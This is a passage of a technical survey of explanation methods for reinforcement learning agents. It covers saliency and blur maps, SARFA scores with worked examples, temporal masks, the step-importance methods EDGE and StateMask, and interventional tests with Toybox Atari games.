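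Strong Breakout agents often send the ball at one part of the wall until it breaks through, after which it bounces between the ceiling and the top bricks and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected the value map to be bright at likely tunnel locations from early in the game, but it was fairly dark until shortly before the tunnelling began. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall was bright, and it stayed bright for another 70 frames. They describe the agent as entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Brightness in the value map shows that those bricks affected the expected score, not that the agent was aiming at them. Atrey and colleagues later tested the tunnel interpretation by experiment.

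#### Readings of weak agents

Agents trained with the same procedure never reached human scores in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. In the maps of several partly trained agents, the corridors were bright, but the ghosts and Pac-Man were not. Pac-Man removes the dots as it moves, which changes how the corridors look. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agents were using the corridors to track Pac-Man's position.

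Because the ghosts were dark, they looked at the reward and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. A caught agent loses only the points it might have earned later, which is a much weaker signal than a penalty. This interpretation has better support than the one for Pong, because the agents did run into ghosts and the reward gives an independent reason why. However, nobody retrained the agents with a penalty to see whether the ghosts would become bright.

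Similar problems appeared in two other games. In Frostbite, the agent has to jump between platforms, but its map was bright over the final goal at the top of the screen rather than over the next platform. In Enduro, the map was bright over the distant mountains rather than over the car the agent needed to avoid.

Greydanus and colleagues also checked the method on agents they had trained with hints hidden in the picture, and surveyed students about the maps. The more recent *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* blurs the frame with the same formula but measures the change in a hidden layer instead of the logits.

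### Masking whole objects

A patch of blur may cover half a ghost and a few dots. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sycara and Iyer, 2018) proposed removing one complete object at a time. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested the same method on people.

They find the objects by template matching. A researcher prepares a small picture of each kind of object, and a program slides it across the screen and marks the places where it matches closely. The program then paints over one object $O$ with the background colour, which gives an altered state $s_o$, and the score is the change in the Q-value of the agent's chosen action $a$:

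$$w = Q(s, a) - Q(s_o, a)$$

Suppose the Q-value of moving right is 8. If it falls to 7 without a cherry, the cherry scores 1, and if it rises to 10 without a ghost, the ghost scores −2. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad". The blur scores have no sign, so they don't make this distinction. In Iyer and colleagues' own Ms. Pac-Man example, where the agent moved right, the gradient map showed only a vague bright region, while the object map showed separate objects in different shades.

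The published count is $2k$ passes for $k$ objects, but $k + 1$ would be enough, because the original frame is the same each time and needs only one pass. A screen with ten objects then needs 11 passes, compared with 256 for the blur.

A person has to choose the objects for an object map in advance, and anything without a template gets no score. If the weak Ms. Pac-Man agents were relying on emptied corridors, a map of ghosts, dots and cherries would have missed it. The words "good" and "bad" are also slightly too strong. Iyer and colleagues say that a good object gives the agent future reward, but the calculation shows only that the network's estimate was higher with the object on the screen.

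*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) changes individual properties of objects in a game with tanks, cities and forts, whose state has a separate layer for each property. It removes tanks, turns friends into enemies, switches cities and forts, and changes sizes and health, with a separate map for each kind of change. The maps can therefore show that an object matters because it is an enemy but not because of its size, which masking the whole object would not reveal.

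### SARFA: scores for the chosen action

Puri and colleagues objected to both the blur and the object scores, because neither separates the reasons for one action from everything else that affects the outputs. Their main example is a chess position in which the engine Stockfish, playing White, moves its bishop to b6 and traps Black's queen and a rook. A knight matters to this move because it protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but both older methods give it a high score, because removing it makes White's position much worse whatever White plays and so lowers every Q-value.

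A black pawn on c6 causes a different problem. Removing it makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive but hardly affects the move to b6. The blur method's formula still marks the pawn as important because it measures change in the whole policy.

Puri and colleagues designed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA) to produce scores with two properties. Specificity means that a feature scores high only if removing it lowers the estimated value of the chosen action more than the values of the other actions. Relevance means that a feature scores low if removing it mainly changes the values of the other actions.

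#### The four formulas

Let $\hat{a}$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original state and $s'$ the altered one. The first formula turns the Q-values into shares that add up to one:

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

The drop in this share, $\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$, measures specificity. If every Q-value falls by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero.

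The second formula does the same for the remaining actions, leaving out the chosen one:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad a \neq \hat{a}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, then compares these shares before and after the alteration:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

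It is zero if the other actions keep their relative standing, and has no upper limit. The third formula converts it to a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no change:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

The last formula combines the two parts by taking their harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either number is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In chess, removing a piece can make some moves illegal and others legal, so the sums include only moves that are legal in both positions. The scores lie between 0 and 1 only when $\Delta p$ is positive. SARFA is therefore suited to finding features that support the chosen action, not those that count against it.

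#### A worked example

An agent has three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so it chooses $a$. In a softmax over all three Q-values, the share of $a$ is $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1) = 0.665$. In a softmax over only the other two, the share of $b$ is 0.731 and the share of $c$ is 0.269.

The first alteration lowers only the Q-value of $a$, giving $(1, 1, 0)$. The share of $a$ falls to 0.422, so $\Delta p = 0.243$. Actions $b$ and $c$ keep their shares, so $K = 1$ and

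$$S = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.243}{1 + 0.243} \approx 0.39$$

The second alteration lowers every Q-value by 1, giving $(1, 0, -1)$. The shares stay the same, so $\Delta p$ and $S$ are both 0.

The third alteration raises only $c$, giving $(2, 1, 2)$. The share of $a$ again falls to 0.422, because $c$ is now just as good. But $b$ and $c$ have swapped shares, so $D_{KL} = 0.462$, $K = 0.684$ and

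$$S = \frac{2 \times 0.684 \times 0.243}{0.684 + 0.243} \approx 0.36$$

The table compares these results with the other two scores. Its blur score uses the Q-values instead of the logits, as Huber and colleagues did for agents with no separate policy output.

| Q-values after the alteration | What changed | Blur score | Drop in Q-value of $a$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Only $a$ got worse | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
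| (1, 0, −1) | All three got worse | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 2) | Only $c$ got better | 2 | 0 | 0.36 |

SARFA distinguishes the first two cases, which the drop in the Q-value alone cannot do, and correctly gives zero to the alteration that leaves the choice unaffected. The blur score is lowest for the only alteration that made $a$ itself less attractive relative to the other actions. It is 1.5 for the uniform change, even though adding the same number to every logit does not change the action probabilities.

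SARFA reduces the score much less for the third alteration. Nothing happened to $a$, so the score should be low under the relevance requirement, but it is 92 percent of the score in the first case. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, which here is $\Delta p$, so lowering $K$ from 1 to 0.684 makes little difference. To halve the score, $D_{KL}$ would have to be about 5.1, eleven times as large. If an agent has only two actions, the single remaining action always has a share of 1, so the relevance term has no effect.

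Whether the third score should be low depends on what one wants to explain. A feature that only affects $c$ does not help explain why $a$ is a good move, but it does explain why the agent chose $a$ over $c$, since the two would be tied without it. Puri and colleagues were explaining why a move is good when they called the black pawn irrelevant.

The scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. Wang and colleagues found an average Q-value gap of 0.04 between actions in Seaquest. If an agent has two actions with that gap, their shares are 0.51 and 0.49, so an alteration that removes the agent's whole preference gives $\Delta p = 0.01$ and a score of about 0.02. If the Q-values were a hundred times larger, the score would be about 0.65. Brightening the map makes small scores visible, but comparisons between games or agents mean little unless their Q-values have similar scales.

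#### What SARFA maps look like

In one chess position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen by capturing a pawn on h7. The SARFA map marks the queen, a rook and a bishop. After Black's king takes the queen, the rook gives checkmate on h5, and the bishop guards the square the king would otherwise escape to. In a Go position, the blur method's formula marks nearly every stone, while SARFA marks a group of four white stones and the black stones that could help capture it.

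Puri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method. They also tested it with chess players, and compared its maps for 100 puzzles with the pieces that three strong players considered important. The harmonic mean matched the players' choices better than an ordinary average, a geometric mean or the smaller of the two numbers. This supports the formula as a way to identify the pieces people consider important, but Stockfish may choose a move for other reasons.

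In independent tests on Ms. Pac-Man, Huber and colleagues found that the other methods often marked the score display, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The display is a good clue to a state's value, but a player does not need it to choose a direction, so a specific method should leave it unmarked. Huber and colleagues also randomized the weights of the network's output layer, and the blur maps changed surprisingly little. The maps depended much more on those weights when they scored only the chosen action instead of all the actions. The original formula's use of all the actions was therefore a weakness, as Puri and colleagues had argued.

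SARFA needs a list of separate actions, so it does not directly apply to a robot that chooses a continuous quantity such as a torque. *ARB4WM* (2026) instead covers a patch of the image and measures the change in the average action in four agents that control a simulated arm reaching for a target. Its maps show only the twentieth frame of one run, so they are just an illustration, but they show that simple masking is still used for newer kinds of agents.

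#### Removing several pieces at once

All these methods change one feature at a time, so they can miss features that can substitute for each other. If two rooks guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing, and both then score zero even though the square needs a guard. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such dependencies can produce incorrect maps.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) removes pieces in many combinations and calculates approximate Shapley values. The scores divide the engine's estimate of White's chance of winning among the pieces, so they explain the evaluation of a position and not the choice of a move. In one position, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributed 0.32 to Black's side, while a free white rook contributed 0.56 to White's. In another, a white pawn scored in Black's favour because it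 blocked a checkmate by White in several of the altered positions. The practical limit was about 14 pieces besides the kings, which have $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ combinations and took about five minutes.

SARFA and this method are also limited because they only remove things from the input. An empty square or an open line can be the reason for a chess move, but it has no piece to remove. Puri and colleagues suggest adding pieces to such squares in future work.

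### Frames the agent could never meet

A smudged ball or a maze without a player does not appear in a normal game. Puri and colleagues give the example of Pong without a paddle. It is unclear what the network's output means for such a screen, as it is for the impossible road signs that marginal averaging creates.

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of states. On-policy states are the ones the agent meets by following its own policy. Off-policy states are the ones only a different policy would reach. Unreachable states are valid positions in the game that no policy could reach from the starting point. A blurred frame is stranger than any of these because it does not show a position in the game.

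An altered input can give misleading results even when it is a valid game position. Witty and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on their own version of Amidar, a game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They then started the game with one line segment already filled in. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. The agent did badly because it had never started from a board like that, so the drop in reward doesn't measure how important the segment was.

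A relevance score mixes this effect with the one researchers want to measure. Let $f$ be the output, and let $v(C)$ be the conditional average that Beechey and colleagues use, taken here over the real frames that match $s$ outside the altered region. The change in output is then

$$f(s) - f(s') = \bigl[f(s) - v(C)\bigr] + \bigl[v(C) - f(s')\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the information, and the second is the error from showing the network an unfamiliar picture. Suppose a Q-value is 10, the average over matching real frames is 9, and the network outputs 4 when a cherry is masked. The cherry scores 6, with 1 coming from the missing information and 5 from the error. If the network had output 10, the cherry would have scored 0. The error can make a feature look more or less important than it is. With thousands of pixels, hardly any two frames match closely enough to calculate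 $v(C)$, so researchers usually can't separate the two parts.

When Huber and colleagues altered the entire screen, their agents sometimes gave it a higher value than the original frame. A screen without any information should get a roughly average value, so these estimates were probably arbitrary, which suggests that the error can be large. The effect also depends on the type of alteration. The background in Ms. Pac-Man is black, so a black patch removes objects, whereas a grey patch adds something new. Huber and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they want to know before choosing between the two.

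The same problem affects classifiers. The unnatural marks that Fong and Vedaldi found in the sky are an example. The problem may be worse for agents, because an agent's training frames all come from its own play in one game, and a good player sees few unusual positions.

In chess, removing a piece can make a position illegal. A valid position needs both kings, so neither Puri and colleagues nor Spinnato removes one. In one of Spinnato's examples, the best move was a king move, but the method could not assign the king any relevance. Removing other pieces can also leave a side in check when it is not its turn. Spinnato then switches the side to move and, if the position is still illegal, counts it as a draw, with a winning chance of 0.5. If White's chance was 0.9 before the removal, this produces a drop of 0.4 that the engine never calculated. Averaging over many combinations of pieces reduces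 the effect of such errors, but it also includes more positions that no real game would reach.

Stockfish probably handles altered inputs better than a network trained on pixels does. The version that Puri and colleagues used searches ahead and applies general rules of thumb, which still work reasonably well when a piece is missing. SARFA's good results in chess may therefore not carry over to Atari, where it uses the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues.

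Smaller, more realistic changes reduce the risk. In the game with tanks and cities, the researchers changed an object's health by only 30 percent, which probably produced states similar to those the agent had already seen. The resulting score is easier to trust, but it measures only the agent's sensitivity to a modest change in health. The agent might respond very differently if the object were about to be destroyed.

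## Methods that look across time steps

The blur that Greydanus and colleagues used alters only the latest frame, so it cannot show what an agent with a memory took from earlier ones. The researchers acknowledged this and ran a small extra test. Their agents' recurrent layer carried a vector of 256 numbers from one step to the next. Because these numbers have no position on the screen, they cannot be blurred, so the researchers shrank the whole vector by 1 percent. This gives the memory slightly less weight relative to the new frame. They then measured how much the policy changed.

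In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball met the paddle. In Space Invaders the pattern was less clear. Greydanus and colleagues called the results preliminary and noted that the policy might be most sensitive to any alteration at that moment. One could check this by also shrinking the signal from the current frame by 1 percent. If both effects peaked together, the peak would reveal little about memory. The test also gives only one number per step, so it cannot show which earlier frame mattered.

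### How far back an agent looks

Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, measure the distance directly. They calculate how fast the agent's output changes with each earlier observation, and use the size of that derivative, $w_t$, as a weight. The temporal range is the average distance back from the last step, $T$:

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T - t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

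If the observations one, two and three steps back have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the range is 2.7 steps.

In tests where the agent must repeat what it saw exactly $k$ steps ago, the range rose with $k$. According to the paper, the range should equal $k$ exactly, which is true for a single output. But in the experiments, each $w_t$ is an average over all later outputs in the window. With $k = 3$ and a window of 10 steps, the formula gives about 5.3, so the range is better for comparing agents than for counting steps.

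Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also checked the range against behaviour by rebuilding the agent's memory from only its last few observations. In the copying tasks, the agent did well again once this window was about one step longer than the measured range. The results for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole and can see nearly everything it needs, are less clear. For the same type of network, the paper gives a range of about 3 steps in one passage and about 10 in another. Cutting the history to the current observation also hurt performance in CartPole, probably because the agent had never run with so short a history, which is the same problem that blurred frames cause.

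Even an accurate measure of this kind does not show what information the agent takes from its memory. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) describes robot policies that overestimated their progress after an interval in which nothing had happened. The policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. Because the demonstrations ran at a steady pace, elapsed time was a good guide to how many repetitions of a task were complete. A high score for memory could therefore mean that a policy remembers events or only that it tracks elapsed time.

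### Masks over several frames

*Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that scores the pixels of past frames as well as the current one. The agents receive the last four frames at every step. A second network produces a mask that gives each pixel in those frames a number between 0 and 1.

The method builds on Granger causality, a statistical idea in which one series counts as a cause of another if it helps to predict it. Taken literally, a region of the screen would be a cause of the agent's actions if hiding it moved them further from the best possible actions. Nobody knows the best possible action in most Atari frames, but the triangle inequality offers a way round this. The extra error from hiding a region cannot be larger than the distance between the agent's output with the region hidden and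 its output without. It is therefore enough to compare the agent with itself. Training the mask $m_t$ minimises

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \Bigl[ D\bigl(\pi(m_t \odot s_t),\, \pi(s_t)\bigr) + \alpha \bigl|v(m_t \odot s_t) - v(s_t)\bigr| \Bigr] - \beta \sum_t \lVert 1 - m_t \rVert_1$$

where $D$ is a distance between action probabilities and $v$ is the agent's value estimate. The first sum penalises any change in the agent's actions or estimates, and the second rewards hiding as much as possible. Shi and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 recorded episodes of 64 steps each. It reuses the agent's own early layers, and after training it needs only one pass to produce a mask.

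The mask marks a small set of pixels that is enough for the agent to keep acting as before. It can leave out one of two areas that carry the same information, and it cannot mark anything older than four frames, so the name "causal" overstates what it shows.

In Enduro, the mask highlighted the other cars in the last two frames, which together show how the cars are moving. Older frames were fainter. Shi and colleagues warn that faint pixels may still matter, because $\beta$ determines how much the mask hides.

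The methods were compared by training new agents that could see only the pixels each method had picked out. Agents trained with the masks averaged 2,903 points in Enduro, compared with 2,369 for SARFA, 1,741 for the blur and 819 for gradients. The order was the same in Seaquest. The masks clearly keep enough information for good play, but they were trained for something very similar, and the other methods were not. A new agent's score also doesn't show which pixels the original agent used.

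Shi and colleagues ran a test that is more informative about time, hiding parts of different frames from an unchanged agent. Hiding parts of any one of the three older frames had no obvious effect, but hiding parts of the current frame did. When they altered the last three frames or all four, the agent's performance nearly collapsed. The older frames can therefore substitute for one another, so scoring them one at a time would make each look unimportant. Puri and colleagues had the same difficulty with chess pieces that do the same job.

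Shi and colleagues also trained agents with a recurrent layer and found that these agents played badly when they received only one frame at a time. They concluded that even agents with a memory generally need stacked frames. But Greydanus and colleagues' agents received single frames and beat human scores in three games, so the result probably depends on the game or the training.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

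Shi and colleagues' mask preserves the agent's actions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target because an agent learns to collect rewards, not to reproduce particular actions. A car that steers left by 0.12 avoids an oncoming car just as well as one that steers left by 0.15, so a mask that must preserve the exact angle may highlight features that make no difference to safety. Matching actions would also give the same explanation for an agent that moves right to catch a ball and one that moves right to avoid a ball, because both take the same action.

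Yang and colleagues therefore look for a small mask that preserves the reward. They cannot train it in the usual way, because the environment's reward function is unknown and has no usable gradient. Instead they treat finding the mask as a new reinforcement learning problem. The original agent acts once on the full state, giving action $a_t$, and once on the masked state, giving $\tilde{a}_t$. The mask network's own reward is

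$$\tilde{r}_t = -\bigl(R(s_t, a_t) - R(s_t, \tilde{a}_t)\bigr)^2$$

and a separate term again favours small masks. Each training episode lasts one step, since otherwise the two actions would lead to different states. A longer version compares the discounted rewards over the next $K$ steps. With $K = 10$, the mask for a simulated car highlighted the same lane markings but further ahead.

The one-step version should struggle when rewards are rare. In Breakout, for example, most actions earn nothing immediately, so even an empty mask would usually preserve the reward. But in three other Atari games, its masks did about as well as those from action matching. Agents that saw only the masked input scored 2,802 with one-step masks and 2,755 with action-matching masks in Enduro, 2,561 and 2,357 in Seaquest, and 738 and 740 in Space Invaders.

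Action matching and reward matching differed most clearly in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards the car for speed and for keeping to the right side of the lane. Action matching highlighted the left white line, the yellow middle line and the right white line, while reward matching mostly highlighted the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed each line from the simulator. The car drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left one and much worse without the right one.

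The yellow line did affect the car's actions, although Yang and colleagues call it redundant. Removing it made the actions of the masked and unmasked agent differ more, and adding two extra yellow lines made them differ less. The line seems to help determine the exact steering without affecting the return, so both maps can be correct. SVERL draws the same distinction between behaviour and outcomes. Yang and colleagues accept that action matching helps people predict what the agent will do.

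Another of their tests is less convincing. They retrained the car without any yellow lines, and action matching still highlighted the yellow line. They took this as proof that the highlight was irrelevant, but a network that never saw yellow lines in training may still react to one, in which case the highlight would be correct.

### Scoring moments instead of features

A mask over pixels does not show which decision won or lost the game. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, score whole time steps by their contribution to the final reward. EDGE needs only recordings of the agent's states, actions and rewards. It fits a model that predicts the final reward $y$ of an episode:

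$$y = \sum_{t} w_t f_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $f_t$ is a number that summarises step $t$, and its weight $w_t$ is the importance of that step. The summaries come from a recurrent network and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs. EDGE applies this assumption to individual steps and to whole episodes.

In the basic version of EDGE, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 40 gets the same importance whether the ball is about to reach the paddle or moving away from it. To explain a particular episode, EDGE can add the steps that are strongly correlated with the important ones.

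Guo and colleagues tested the scores by replaying a recorded episode up to the longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps, forcing random actions during that run, and then letting the agent finish the game. If the run takes up a fraction $p_l$ of the episode and the reward changes by a fraction $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the fidelity score is

$$\log p_l - \log p_d$$

and lower is better. A run of 10 steps out of 200 that turns a win into a loss scores $\log 0.05 - \log 1 \approx -3.0$. If the reward changes by only a tenth of the maximum, the score is about −0.7. Unlike editing pixels, this test produces only situations that the game itself can reach.

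EDGE had the best fidelity in Pong and in two contests between simulated robots, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend. The researchers also found the 30 steps that were most often critical across 2,000 won games and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. The win rate in Pong fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the next best method. In the other two games, EDGE led by only one or two points, which is within the variation between runs. The scores also helped defend a runner against an opponent that had learned to make it lose by deliberately falling over. Hiding the opponent from the runner at the critical steps raised the runner's win rate by 35 points.

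#### StateMask

*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with EDGE, takes a different approach because EDGE's predictions were poor for long games. It trains a second network to replace as many of the agent's actions as possible with random ones without changing the agent's total reward. At each step, this network outputs 0 to keep the agent's action or 1 to randomise it. A state's importance is the probability that the network outputs 0. In Pong, a state scores low when the ball is flying towards the opponent, because a random move then does no harm, and high when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

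The second network learns by reinforcement learning, with the original agent frozen as part of the environment. Its objective is to minimise

$$\left|\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar{\pi})\right|$$

where $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $\bar{\pi}$ the original agent and $\pi$ the agent with some actions randomised. A minimum share of randomised steps rules out the trivial solution of leaving everything alone. Across 10 games the reward changed by 5.17 percent on average and by at most 14.98 percent.

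Cheng and colleagues repeated the fidelity test and found that StateMask did better than EDGE and two methods based on value estimates, Value-max and LazyMDP. Value-max picks the states with the highest estimated value, and LazyMDP picks those where the best action is much better than the average one. They also forced random actions at the most important 10 percent of steps, and the table gives the resulting fall in win rate in percentage points.

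| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask has the largest number in every row, though its lead in Connect 4 is small. It has an advantage because its training uses the same operation as the test. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE lowered the win rate by 35 points in its own paper but by only 2.6 points here. The two attacks chose their steps differently, so the results evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

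Using the scores to repair agents achieved much less. Cheng and colleagues retrained agents from the critical steps in four of these games, which raised win rates by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Knowing which moments are important makes it easy to damage an agent's play, but repairing it also requires knowing what the agent should have done.

StateMask can also miss important steps whose effects cancel out. If a random action at one step would lower the total by 5 points and a random action at another would raise it by 5, randomising both leaves the total unchanged, so both steps look unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

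#### Later versions

*RICE* (2024) simplifies StateMask's training by giving the second network a bonus for every action it randomises, and then restarts the agent's training from critical states. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends the idea to teams. Each agent has its own mask and shares the states it has already randomised so that the others can explore elsewhere. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses EDGE's model in a defence against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave.

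Other recent work scores the steps of agents built on language models. *CARL* (2025) examines an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The method resamples the action at one step from the agent's policy and measures the standard deviation of the final reward. More than half of the states had almost no effect on the outcome, while about 10 percent had a standard deviation above 0.4. Resampling from the policy seems better than using random actions, because it tests actions the agent might actually take.

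*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) has the agent complete an unfinished run many times and averages the results. A jump in the average marks a step that changed the chance of success. *CRISP* (2026) instead labels steps using written criteria, under which a step is critical only if the evidence for the final answer would be incomplete without it. This doesn't require running the agent again, but the labels are judgements about a transcript rather than measurements of the agent.

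### Three questions about one trajectory

Consider a robot that walks through a small maze in five steps:

1. It sees an arrow on the wall pointing left, and walks on.
2. It picks up a key. It could also have walked past, and there is no way back.
3. It walks down a corridor, with the arrow out of sight.
4. It reaches a junction and turns left. A wrong turn would cost 1 point, because it would have to turn round.
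5. It comes to a door, which opens because it has the key, and receives 10 points.

The pixels in the current frame that influenced the robot's left turn at step 4 are probably the edges of the walls that show a junction. The earlier observation that influenced the turn was the arrow at step 1. Picking up the key at step 2 mattered ten times as much to the result as the turn did. A random choice at step 2 would reduce the robot's expected return from 10 to 5, while a random choice at step 4 would reduce it to 9.5.

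| Method | Pixels behind the action | Earlier observation behind it | Step that decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, SARFA | Yes | No | No |
| Shrinking the memory vector | No | Only whether memory mattered | No |
| Temporal range | No | Only the average distance back | No |
| Mask of Shi and colleagues | Yes | Within the last four frames | No |
| Mask of Yang and colleagues | Pixels that preserve the reward | No | No |
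| EDGE, StateMask | No | No | Yes |

No method in the table answers all three questions. The mask of Shi and colleagues comes closest, but it could not cover the arrow if the corridor were one step longer. Yang and colleagues use a single mask for all the stacked frames, so the mask cannot distinguish old frames from new ones. The temporal range is computed from derivatives that include a score for every feature of every earlier observation, but averaging them into one number loses this detail.

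EDGE might also fail on the third question. If the robot picked up the key in every recorded run, the final reward would never vary with that choice, and EDGE could not learn that it mattered. Cheng and colleagues point out more generally in their 2025 survey that methods based on recordings cannot measure the importance of states missing from the recordings. StateMask would test what happens when the robot walks past the key, but it has to run the agent in the maze or a simulator.

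In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025) look forward instead, splitting the value of an action into the outcome expected at each future step. For the left turn, this would show 10 points expected one step later, but not that those points depend on the key.

One could use StateMask to find the decisive step and a pixel method to explain the action there. This would explain why the robot picked up the key, but explaining the turn would still require a separate analysis with a method that covers time steps as far back as the arrow.

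## Controlled tests of whether the maps are right

A relevance map can look sensible and still be wrong about the agent. To check it, researchers need independent knowledge of what the agent relies on. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes knowing which features determine the correct answer from knowing which features the model uses, including any it ought to ignore. Fidelity concerns only the features the model uses. If an agent bases its moves on the score display, a faithful map must mark the display, even though a good player doesn't need it.

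### Planted cues

One way to know what an agent uses is to give it a cue so useful that it will learn to rely on it. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which showed the action that a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, which an agent could do by using the hints and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself.

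Training ended after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at least as well as the human baselines. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games. This is good evidence that the maps depend on what the network has learned, because the control agents also had hint pixels on their screens, and a method that merely marked small bright dots would have marked them for both kinds of agent.

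It was an easy case, though, because the hints stayed in one place, away from the game objects, and contained the whole answer, and the researchers knew where to look. They also did not report how large the difference was. In some frames, the maps of the hint-reading agents also marked the ball. Nobody knew whether that was correct, because the experiment established what the maps should show only for the hints.

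Bastings and colleagues proposed a stricter test for text classifiers, which Sarpong and Commey describe. Researchers plant certain words as shortcuts, verify that the trained model uses them, and then check whether a relevance method ranks those words near the top. Greydanus and colleagues could have tested their Atari agents in a similar way, by showing a hint for the wrong action and seeing whether the agent followed it, but they describe no such check.

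Their agents also learned from labelled frames, as a classifier would, rather than from rewards. Huber and colleagues explain that it is hard to plant cues for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent because there is no ready-made dataset to modify and it is unclear how an artificial feature should affect long-term decisions. The hint-pixel test therefore shows that blurring can find a decisive cue in a network that labels game frames, but it is weaker evidence about agents that learn by trial and error.

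### Changing the game

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 46 claims based on saliency maps and found that researchers had tested only three. They ran their own tests with Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten so that researchers can change details such as the positions of objects. The game redraws the screen after each change, so the agent sees a properly drawn frame rather than a smudged one.

They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

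| Intervention | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods use distortions, which may not correspond to any change in the game. In research on causality, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that also alters something it was meant to leave unchanged. Whether an intervention is fat-hand depends on the concept being studied. Moving all the bricks sideways, for example, preserves a tunnel but changes its distance from the paddle, so it would be a fat-hand intervention for someone studying the effect of the paddle's position.

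Atrey and colleagues also stated each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. This form makes it easier to identify evidence against the claim. They tested three claims on actor-critic agents, making gradient, blur and object maps of the same altered states.

#### A tunnel that moves

Bright patches over gaps in the brick wall on relevance maps had encouraged the idea that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues found such a patch in a map of their own agent. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to identify a tunnel and send the ball there, the patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways.

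The patch became fainter when they moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have explained this. To check, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern around the tunnel still did not match the original. They concluded that the brightness depends heavily on where the tunnel is. They did not quantify the change, so this result rests on comparing maps by eye.

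#### A false score

In the maps for Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues considered two explanations. The agent might have learned to associate a rising score with reward, or it might have memorised which action to take at each score, since the game is deterministic.

They altered the displayed score in four ways and averaged 50 samples of each over the first 1,000 time steps. All four alterations changed the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died early. But the score display stayed about as bright in the object maps as it had been in the original run. The table gives the correlation between the changes in reward and brightness, both relative to the original run.

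| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
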